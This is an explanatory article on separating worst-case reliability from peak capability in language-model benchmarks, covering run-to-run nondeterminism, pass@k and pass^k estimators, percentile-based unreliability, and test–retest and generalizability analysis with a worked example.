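# Measuring gains in worst-case reliability and in peak capability in language models

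## Why one accuracy score cannot show both reliability and peak capability

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A task is one question or assignment (an "item" in psychometrics, the study of mental tests), and a run is one attempt by a model at one task. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tasks are 500 problem reports from software projects, and a model passes a task if its change to the code satisfies a set of automated tests. A benchmark's headline result is usually accuracy, the share of tasks that the model passed.

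Developers often use accuracy to compare two versions of one model. They first train a model to predict text. All later training, such as fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, is called post-training. In a comparison, the base model is the version before a round of post-training. For example, DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B, a general model, that was trained further for programming. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran both models on SWE-bench Verified ten times with the same supporting software in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% and DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%.

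The two averages don't show how that gain came about. DeepSWE-preview might fail less often on problems that Qwen3-32B could already solve in some attempts, it might solve problems that Qwen3-32B never solved, or both. The difference matters because someone who hands routine work to a model needs fewer failures on that work, while someone who can check many attempts and keep the best one gains more from newly solvable problems.

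### Why a model passes a task once and fails it the next time

The distinction between reliability and peak capability only makes sense because a model's outcomes vary from run to run. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called the decoder picks one. Usually the decoder samples, meaning it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token.

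A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested this in a 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It requested 1,000 answers at temperature zero to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City.

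The variation arises because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributed changes in the order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines rejected that as the main explanation, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results a thousand times in a row. It argued instead that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, the batch size changes with the load, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence for this explanation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026)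 also traces the variation to batching.

A rounding difference changes the text only when the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, but Yuan and colleagues found that such near-ties are common in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition at temperature zero had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The variation disappeared with more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

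Agents, which are models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading the results, add further sources of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists the places where variation can enter: token sampling, the serving hardware and software, assembling the prompt from memory and search results, parsing the model's output into actions, and the responses of tools and websites. Fixing the random seed can make the sampling repeatable, but web pages and databases can still change between runs.

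Small differences between runs can also lead to different outcomes. In one case from Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class named Paginator in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero produced identical output for 93 tokens. Then the first continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the second with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

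In the same experiments, setting the temperature to zero did not make total scores any steadier, and it can distort what is being measured. It cut DeepSWE-preview's average from 34.4% to 19.2%, below the 22.3% that Qwen3-32B reached at temperature zero. A success rate depends on the model's settings and tools as well as the model itself, so a comparison has to hold these fixed or at least report them.

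### An average over tasks and over runs

Given fixed conditions, each task *i* has a per-task success probability *pᵢ*: the share of runs that the model would pass if it attempted the task without limit. Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks and the evaluator makes *m* runs of each. Write *xᵢⱼ* = 1 if run *j* on task *i* passes and 0 if it fails. Then

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [ (1/*m*) Σⱼ *xᵢⱼ* ] ≈ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *pᵢ*

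The inner average, over runs, estimates *pᵢ*. The outer average, over tasks, combines the *pᵢ* into one number and discards their spread. An accuracy of 50% could come from a model that always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest, or from one with an even chance on every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Most published scores also rest on a single run per task (*m* = 1), which is too few to give a useful estimate of any single *pᵢ*.

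Jo and Wilson (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference about capability that depends on a theory of what being capable means, although people treat it as a direct measurement. Plain averaging assumes that every task is equally informative.

Repeated runs show that current models come in both shapes. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that require operating a desktop computer. It fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs and six tasks in none, so nearly all its failures sat on the same few tasks. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, found a very different picture on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line. Claude Fable 5.1 had 43 passes on record, and 21 of those tasks did not pass in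 all five runs. Over the five models tested, the same was true of 68 out of 180 recorded passes. (These are different models on different tasks, so the contrast is no ranking.)

Five runs are a small sample. On another benchmark, Sediqin and colleagues ran the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 setup in two separate campaigns. Results were unstable on 25% of 87 tasks in one campaign and on 46% of a 50-task subset in the other.

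A total score can stay stable while results on individual tasks vary, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. *AgentLens* (2026) tested the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 programming scenarios. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 scenarios passed formal checks in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, total scores varied between rounds by 0.6 to 3.9 points, while the result of one agent on one task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average.

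### Failure floor, peak capability and four kinds of worst case

Two quantities can replace the single average. The failure floor is how badly a model does in its worst runs on tasks it is able to solve. Peak capability is what it can achieve in its best runs, including tasks it solves only rarely. (Reliability in this sense is a property of the model; psychometricians also use the word for the steadiness of a test.)

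Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured peak capability and reliability separately in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They ran each instruction ten times and scored each run from 0 to 100. They called the 90th percentile of the scores aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles unreliability. They point out that a fall in the average score from 90 to 60 could come from lower aptitude, higher unreliability, or both. When they gave models an instruction piece by piece over several turns instead of all at once, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, but the reason for measuring the two separately also applies to newer models.

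A model's best run does not show how reliable it is. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model scored only 0.10 in another run. Percentiles are crude for pass-or-fail tasks, since every run scores 0 or 1. The natural measures for these tasks are *p*, the probability that a single run succeeds, or measures that build on it: pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all *k* do.

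"Worst case" is a looser term than "failure floor", and people use it for at least four things:

- **The worst runs on a solvable task.** A model that can fix a certain bug fails to fix it one time in ten. This is the failure floor as defined above.
- **The worst tasks.** Some tasks have a much lower *p* than the rest, perhaps zero. A model can be perfectly consistent and still do terribly here, by failing the same tasks every time.
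- **The rate of rare failures.** A model passes almost always, and what matters is whether it fails once in a thousand runs or once in a million. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.
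- **Failure under deliberate attack.** Someone searches for an input that makes the model fail. The failure rate then depends on the attacker's skill and persistence, so no fixed *p* describes it.

Attacks need separate methods and are not discussed further here. The other three all concern ordinary use, but each can change independently of the others, as a small example shows.

### Two models with the same score

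Suppose a base model attempts 100 tasks: 40 easy, 40 medium and 20 hard. Two different rounds of post-training produce two versions, F (for fewer failures) and C (for new capability).

| Model | *p* on 40 easy tasks | *p* on 40 medium tasks | *p* on 20 hard tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 56% |
| F | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 68% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 68% |

In an average run, the base model passes 36 easy tasks and 20 medium ones, for a score of 56. F passes 40 easy and 28 medium tasks, and C passes 36 easy, 20 medium and 12 hard tasks. Both score 68, a gain of 12 points, but F solves only tasks that the base model could already solve, and C is just as unreliable as the base model on those tasks. With unlimited attempts, the base model and F would each solve 80 tasks, and C would solve all 100.

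Averaging over more runs would reduce the noise in the two accuracy scores, but both would converge to 68%. The score from a single run of the whole benchmark varies around that value. If the outcomes are independent, each task contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number of passes, and the standard deviation of the score is 2.9 percentage points for F and 4.3 for C.

Whether a model has raised the floor depends on which floor is meant. F raises it only for the worst runs of tasks that the base model could solve, while C raises it only for the worst tasks. The lowest *p* of any task rises from 0 to 0.5 in C but stays at 0 in F. Even under the definition used here, a fair comparison requires a fixed set of tasks. Averaged over the tasks each model can solve, the failure rate is 30% for the base model, 15% for F and 32% for C. C's rate is higher than the base model's, although no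 task got worse, because the average now includes 20 newly solvable tasks on which C still fails 40% of the time. On the 80 tasks that the base model could solve, C's failure rate stays at 30%.

The example leaves out rare failures by setting F's *p* on easy tasks to 1.0. If the true value were 0.999, one run of all 40 easy tasks would still show no failures 96% of the time. A *p* of 0 is as hard to establish as a *p* of 1.0, since a task with *p* = 0.05 produces ten failures in a row about 60% of the time.

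Real tasks don't come labeled easy, medium and hard, and an evaluator can't infer the labels from which tasks flipped between one run of the base model and one run of the new version. On average, F would pass about 18 tasks that the base model had just failed, even though F has no new capability, and C would pass about 26. Even a second run of the unchanged base model would pass about 14 tasks that it failed the first time. The evaluator therefore needs to find out which measurements can distinguish F from C, and how many runs, tasks and models those measurements require.

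## Measuring best and worst results over repeated attempts

An evaluator who runs each task several times can measure how often a model succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time. In the example of models F and C, a different kind of post-training affects each rate.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a model attempts task *i* independently *k* times. All *k* runs fail with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ, and all *k* succeed with probability *pᵢ*ᵏ. Averaging over *N* tasks gives

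pass@*k* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ]

pass^*k* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *pᵢ*ᵏ

At *k* = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal accuracy. As *k* grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks with *p* above 0, and pass^k falls towards the share with *p* equal to 1. A task with *p* = 0.5 contributes 0.996 to pass@8 and 0.004 to pass^8.

Pass@k is the older measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) credits it to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, and uses it to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. On three of the problems, its success probabilities per attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, it would have about a 39% chance of solving the third at least once.

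Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is equivalent to having an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of *k* attempts. Much of the gain from repeated attempts disappears without the oracle. A further trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems in at least one of 100 attempts, but the attempt with the highest average log-probability was correct for only 44.5%. Pass@k therefore describes peak capability for someone who can recognize a correct answer.

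*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company can't attempt a refund eight times and keep the best result. A language model plays the customer, the agent changes orders or flight bookings in a database, and a program compares the final database with the only correct outcome. GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models, passed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had had a *p* of 0.61, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have had a *p* close to 1 on many of the tasks. Newer agent benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026) report both pass@k and pass^k.

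Pass^k refers to *k* repeats of the same task. The chance that a model succeeds on all of *k* different random tasks is roughly its accuracy to the power *k*, which is lower than pass^k whenever *p* differs between tasks. The base model in the example would succeed on all of eight random tasks about 1% of the time, while its pass^8 is 17%.

### Estimating both from a limited number of runs

An evaluator doesn't know *p*. The simplest approach is to make exactly *k* runs of each task and check whether any of them, or all of them, succeeded, but this gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead made *n* runs of each task, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counted the successes, *c*. Write choose(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. The estimates for one task are then

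pass@*k* ≈ 1 − choose(*n* − *c*, *k*) / choose(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* ≈ choose(*c*, *k*) / choose(*n*, *k*)

The first formula is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain at least one success, and the second is the share that contain only successes. Each set is a fair sample of *k* attempts, so the average over all sets is an unbiased estimate. For example, if a model succeeds in 7 runs out of 10, then 119 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 0.99. Only successes appear in 35 of the sets, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.29.

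In these formulas *k* can't exceed *n*, because they are based on choosing *k* runs from *n*. No other formula computed from *c* avoids this limit, because its expected value is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *n*, while *p*ᵏ has degree *k*. So five runs can't give an unbiased estimate of pass^8 unless the evaluator adds an assumption about how *p* varies across tasks.

A common shortcut for estimating pass^k is to raise the observed success rate to the power *k*. Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, uses this formula, (*c*/*n*)ᵏ. The error is small in Schmid's example of 70 successes in 100 runs with *k* = 3, where the shortcut gives 0.343 and the unbiased formula 0.339. The error can be much larger with few runs. On a task with *p* = 0.5, the true pass^8 is 0.004, but the shortcut applied to eight runs gives 0.032 on average, eight times the true value. For the base model as a whole,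 it would give about 0.24 instead of 0.17. The shortcut overestimates because *p*ᵏ curves upward, so a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an unlucky set lowers it. The matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ, gives estimates that are too low.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With *n* = *k* = 8, each task's estimate is either 1 or 0, and the standard error of the base model's estimated pass^8 over the 100 tasks is 3.2 percentage points. With 24 runs per task, it falls to 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per problem for values of *k* up to 100.

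### Thresholds between one success and all successes

Requiring every run to succeed is strict, and requiring only one is lenient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed a measure that covers the range between. Their G-Pass@k is the probability that at least a share τ of *k* runs succeeds. For one task the estimate is

G-Pass@*k*(τ) ≈ Σⱼ choose(*c*, *j*) · choose(*n* − *c*, *k* − *j*) / choose(*n*, *k*)

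where *j* runs from τ*k*, rounded up, to *c*. Each term is the share of picks with exactly *j* successes. When τ is close to 0, one success is enough and the formula becomes pass@k. When τ is 1, it becomes pass^k.

For the shared example at *k* = 8, the true values are as follows.

| Model | At least 1 of 8 (pass@8) | At least 4 of 8 (τ = 0.5) | At least 6 of 8 (τ = 0.75) | All 8 (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
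| Base | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Models F and C, which accuracy doesn't distinguish, differ in the outer columns. F more than doubles pass^8 and leaves pass@8 unchanged. C raises pass@8 to almost 1 but barely changes pass^8, because a task with *p* = 0.6 has less than a 2% chance of passing eight times in a row. Both models improve in the middle columns, where C is ahead of F at a threshold of four successes and behind it at six.

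Liu and colleagues also average G-Pass@k over the thresholds above one half. At *k* = 8 this index is 0.37 for the base model, 0.57 for F and 0.43 for C. C scores higher than the base model even though it is no steadier on any task the base model could solve, so the index, as a single number, has the same weakness as accuracy.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues made 48 runs per problem on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and exam problems in mathematics, with *k* = 16. DeepSeek R1 scored 83.6% when half the runs had to succeed and 69.5% when all 16 did. For QwQ-32B-Preview, the same change cut the score from 74.9% to 40.1%. The choice of measure can also change a ranking. When each model always took the most probable token, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1% and Mistral Large 41.6%, but on the all-16 measure Mistral Large was slightly ahead, at 32.9% against 31.0%. (All these models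 are now old.)

They also varied the number of runs, *n*, from 16 to 240. They recommend at least 3*k* runs because the estimates fluctuated when *n* was small and settled as it grew. Since the formula is unbiased for any *n* of at least *k*, these fluctuations are sampling noise.

### Aptitude and unreliability in multi-turn conversations

Percentiles are better suited to the many tasks that have graded scores instead of a pass or a fail. Laban and colleagues calculated aptitude (*A*, the 90th percentile) and unreliability (*U*, the 90th percentile minus the 10th) for each instruction, then averaged over instructions. They used 600 instructions of six kinds: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, elementary mathematics, captions for tables, and summaries of many documents. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with fifteen models.

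For the split instructions, a simulated user revealed the pieces one at a time. One mathematics problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the production rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages. In a control condition, a single message listed all the pieces. Models kept about 95% of their score in this condition, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

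Giving instructions in pieces cut the average score by 39%. Aptitude fell 16% and unreliability rose 112%, but these percentages have different bases, so they can't be compared directly. The gap between the best and worst runs of a split instruction averaged about 50 points. If that gap is roughly equal to unreliability (*U*), then *U* rose by about 26 points, from 24 to 50. Aptitude fell by at most 16 points, because scores are on a 100-point scale. Most of the loss was therefore in the worse runs.

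Laban and colleagues suggest that this happens because models often propose a full solution before they have all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then hold on to their early answer. Whether a run goes wrong depends on what the model happens to assume. With complete instructions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the unreliability of two GPT-4o models by 50–80%. It helped much less when the instructions were split across a conversation, where an unreliability of about 30 points remained even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature zero.

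The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and still found an average accuracy loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

It is less clear that the loss is always one of reliability. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the design with 750 questions that require combining several facts. They tested ten models, with and without a system that retrieves documents, and scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Splitting the question had different effects in the two settings:

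| Change when the question arrives in pieces | Aptitude | 10th percentile | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieval | −1.9 | −8.2 | 13.4 → 19.7 |
| Without retrieval | −4.0 | −3.8 | 16.5 → 16.3 |

With retrieval, the result resembles that of Laban and colleagues. Without it, good and bad runs got worse by about the same amount, and unreliability didn't change. The averages alone would not show this difference or the wider spread in Gemma-4-31B's results with retrieval. That model's mean score fell by only 0.7 points, but its unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0, because its best runs improved while its worst runs got worse.

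*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also disputes that long conversations are inherently unstable. GPT-5.2 dropped from 92.7% to 48.5% when instructions arrived in pieces, which the paper attributes to unclear user intent. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B using only the model's own behavior on complete instructions as a guide to correct answers, and its accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. That suggests the model already had most of the ability it needed, but average accuracy can't confirm this because it doesn't show whether the best runs also improved.

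### A stronger model that mostly gained reliability

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, applied the same two ideas to a comparison between models. Each of their 90 cases is a failure in a cloud software system, and the model has to name the component that caused it. They ran GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol three times on each case. Three runs are too few for percentiles, so they used the best and worst runs instead. When answers are only right or wrong, aptitude becomes the share of cases solved at least once, which estimates pass@3, and *A* − *U* becomes the share solved in all three runs, which estimates pass^3.

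Sol's aptitude was only 2–7 points higher than Luna's, but its unreliability was 7–8 points, compared with 32–36 for Luna. The share of cases solved every time was therefore roughly 26 to 36 points higher for Sol. Luna could already solve most of what Sol solved, but not dependably. This is good evidence that a large accuracy gain (from 69% to 87% with the Codex coding agent) can come mainly from failing less often on cases the model could already solve. The comparison is between two different models, so it doesn't show the effect of one round of post-training.

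Changing the software around the model had a different effect. The share of cases Luna solved at least once was 10–11 points higher when it could investigate over many steps than when it had to answer from one prepared package of evidence, while its unreliability was about the same. Bi and colleagues call this the opposite of what Laban and colleagues found. The two results don't really conflict, because the user in Laban and colleagues' conversation study withholds information the model needs, while the extra turns in Bi and colleagues' failure study let the model look for information it would otherwise not have.

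### How far the pass rate overstates dependable success

Pass^k indicates how many tasks a user can rely on the model to complete without checking and retrying. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on the 100 most recently published problems of a programming practice site, five times per problem with each of two prompts. For each model, they compared the ordinary pass rate with pass^5, the share of problems that the model passed in all five runs (estimated with *n* = *k* = 5).

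The pass rate was always higher than the share of problems solved in every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, at 17.8 points. It passed 53.8% of its runs but solved only 36% of the problems every time. Qwen-Turbo passed 34.4% of its runs, and its gap was only 2.4 points because it nearly always passed or nearly always failed a given problem.

Across all models and prompts, pass rate had a correlation of 0.985 with the share of problems solved in all five runs, so ranking models by pass rate usually gives about the right order. It can still mislead when models are close together. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pass rate one point below that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it solved 43% of the problems in all five runs, seven points more than Gemini.

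Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that simple probability predicts a gap, which should be largest for middling models because outcomes vary most when *p* is near 0.5. The size of the gap for a given model can't be predicted from theory because it depends on how *p* varies across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same average *p* but quite different spreads.

### What else can move these measures

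Pass^k goes up with any increase in *p*, even one that doesn't make the model more consistent. A model that always passes 56 tasks out of 100 and never passes the others has a pass^8 of 0.56. If it always passes 68 after post-training and never passes the rest, its pass^8 rises to 0.68. The model was perfectly consistent before and after, and the entire gain comes from newly solved tasks. In the example, new tasks add little to model C's pass^8 only because their *p* is 0.6. If their *p* were 1, C's pass^8 would be 0.37, not far behind F's.

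Conversely, part of a gain in pass@k can reflect better reliability rather than new capability. On a task where *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.5, pass@8 rises from 0.34 to nearly 1, even though the model could already solve the task occasionally. A larger *k* reduces this confusion but requires more runs.

Dividing pass^k by accuracy doesn't remove the effect of the average. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer service agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness as pass^3/pass@1. If *p* were the same on every task, this ratio would be *p*², which still depends on the average. For the example models, the ratio is 0.61 for the base, 0.79 for F and 0.57 for C. C looks less robust than the base model only because its 20 new, less dependable tasks lower the ratio, just as they raised its average failure rate.

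Measures of spread such as unreliability are 0 both for a model that never succeeds and for one that always succeeds. On a pass-or-fail task where a model succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of a single run is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. Unreliability therefore tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, whatever caused the improvement.

The ceiling could explain part of Bi and colleagues' result. If *p* were the same for all 90 cases, three-run unreliability would be 3*p*(1 − *p*). As accuracy rose from 69% to 87%, unreliability would fall from 64 points to 34, or by about half. It actually fell by at least three quarters, so the ceiling is probably not the whole explanation.

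Percentiles from few runs are also biased. A pass-or-fail task with *p* = 0.8 has a true 10th percentile of 0 and a true 90th percentile of 100, so its *U* is 100. With the usual linear interpolation between scores, ten runs give a *U* of 65 on average, and five runs give 51. With three runs, the best score minus the worst averages 48. Values from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

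Using the same number of runs before and after training doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bias depends on *p*. With ten runs, a task with *p* = 0.5 has an average *U* of 98. If training raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, measured unreliability would drop from 98 to 65, although the true value would stay at 100. The true value doesn't change even though the model passes more often, which is a reason to prefer pass^k for pass-or-fail tasks. Handa and Azad, who had five runs per question, call their percentiles descriptive.

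Even ten runs can be too few to draw conclusions about a single task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how similar an agent's sequences of tool calls were over ten runs. Comparing scores from one half of the runs with scores from the other half gave a reliability of only 0.66, and the paper recommends at least 30 runs.

Sampling temperature also affects the results. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. Higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, which helps when a single success is enough. Raising the temperature can therefore make an unchanged model appear to gain peak capability.

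Finally, pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Blind guessing gives a pass@8 of 0.90 on a question with four options and 0.996 on a yes-or-no question. With more possible answers, guessing still succeeds but needs more attempts. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses include it 63% of the time. Lucky guesses are a particular concern at the large values of *k* where a base model can overtake its trained version.

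Guessing hardly raises pass^k, since the probability of guessing correctly eight times in a row on a four-option question is about 1 in 65,000. *CAT* (2025) takes a similar approach to multiple-choice tests. It plots accuracy against increasingly strict consistency requirements and summarizes the curve in an index that gives less credit for results near chance. For pass@k, it is better to use tasks where a guess is very unlikely to be right, such as writing a program that must pass a thorough set of tests.

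## Test–retest reliability and stable weaknesses

Pass@k and pass^k describe how one model does over repeated attempts. Psychologists have long used repetition to check the test itself, by giving the same people the same test twice and comparing the scores. Evaluators now do this with language models, and "reliability" has come to cover two different properties, one of the test and one of the model. Test–retest reliability is how closely a test reproduces the same models' scores or ranking when it is given again. Consistency is how reliably a model gets the same outcome each time it repeats a task. Either can be high while the other is low, and only consistency bears directly on the failure floor.

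### Consistent models with an unreliable ranking

Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus an error. For a language model, the true score is its average over unlimited runs. Test–retest reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between models:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

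Test–retest reliability can be poor even when models' outcomes rarely change between runs. Suppose a large group of models takes a 100-task benchmark, and each model always passes some tasks, always fails others, and has an even chance of passing the other four. On average, two runs of the same model agree on 98% of tasks. Suppose also that a third of the models have a true accuracy of 67%, a third 68% and a third 69%. The true scores then have a variance of 0.67 (in squared percentage points), and the four uncertain tasks add an error variance of 1, so the reliability is 0.67/1.67, or 0.40.

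In another group, each model has the same *p* on every task, and a third of the models are at each of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Two runs of the same model agree on only 55% of tasks, where two coin flips would agree on 50%. But the true scores now have a variance of 267 against an error variance of 22, so the reliability is 0.92. The test ranks these erratic models well because their true scores are far apart.

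Real benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested each of seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. They sent every question through both the API (the interface that other programs use) and the chatbot website, five times through each. Two runs of a question by the same route gave the same result, right or wrong, 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time through the chatbots.

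The ranking of the seven systems was much less stable. The correlation between the API ranking and the chatbot ranking averaged 0.52. It was 0.11 on MMLU, a general knowledge test with scores from about 92% to 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, another knowledge test with scores from about 12% to 63%. This isn't a pure retest, because a chatbot adds hidden instructions and other software that can change the model's behavior. Still, it illustrates how easily a ranking changes when the systems' scores are close.

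The problem grows when evaluators compare only the best models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. Differences between the tested systems accounted for about 4% to 19% of the variance in scores, depending on the question set. Among ten current frontier models, that share was only 1.9–4.2% on three of the four sets.

Reliability also depends on what the evaluator wants to rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam, et al., 2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Reliability was 0.935–0.994 for rankings of complete agents, but 0.148–0.841 for rankings of the underlying models, which are meant to hold across scaffolds. An advantage that a newly trained model shows with one scaffold might therefore shrink or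 disappear with another.

### Four sources of variation

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, splits the variation in benchmark results into four parts. Write *pₛᵢ* for the success probability of model *s* on task *i*. It has four terms:

*pₛᵢ* = μ + *aₛ* + *bᵢ* + *cₛᵢ*

Here μ is the average over all models and tasks, *aₛ* is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and *bᵢ* is the same for the task. The last term, *cₛᵢ*, is the model-by-task interaction, which is what remains after the other three terms. A model that has memorized the answer to a question has a positive interaction on that question. A stable weakness is a negative interaction, meaning that the model fails a task more often than we would expect from its average and the task's difficulty.

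A single run adds chance, because its outcome is a pass with probability *pₛᵢ* and otherwise a fail. The variance of single outcomes is therefore

total variance = *V*(model) + *V*(task) + *V*(interaction) + *V*(run)

where *V*(run), the run-to-run residual, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). For the base model, F and C on the 100 tasks of the shared example, the four parts are as follows.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
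|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.003 | 1.4% |
| Task | 0.075 | 32.7% |
| Model-by-task interaction | 0.017 | 7.5% |
| Run-to-run residual | 0.135 | 58.4% |

Much of the interaction comes from the 20 hard tasks. Each model's general level and the difficulty of those tasks predict a *p* of 0.24 for both C and F, but C's actual *p* is 0.6 and F never passes any of them. So the interaction contains information about new capability that the model averages lack, since C and F have the same average.

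Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, uses these parts to predict how well a test would rank models. If a test has *N* tasks and each model runs every task *n* times, the generalizability coefficient is

*G* = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(interaction)/*N* + *V*(run)/(*N* × *n*)]

For the three example models, *G* is 0.68 with one run per task and 0.91 with ten. With F and C alone, *V*(model) is 0, so *G* is 0 for any number of runs.

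*V*(task) doesn't appear in *G* because a harder set of tasks lowers every model's score without changing the ranking. *V*(task) matters when the score itself is important, for example when a company requires 90% accuracy. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the formula for this case, the absolute coefficient Φ, which includes such shared effects in the error. For the example models with one run per task, Φ is 0.58.

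The interaction counts as error in *G* because the formula assumes that the next test will use new tasks, on which each model will have different strengths and weaknesses. If an evaluator reuses the same tasks, the same weaknesses recur and help reproduce the earlier scores. A benchmark can therefore have excellent test–retest reliability partly because each model keeps failing the same tasks.

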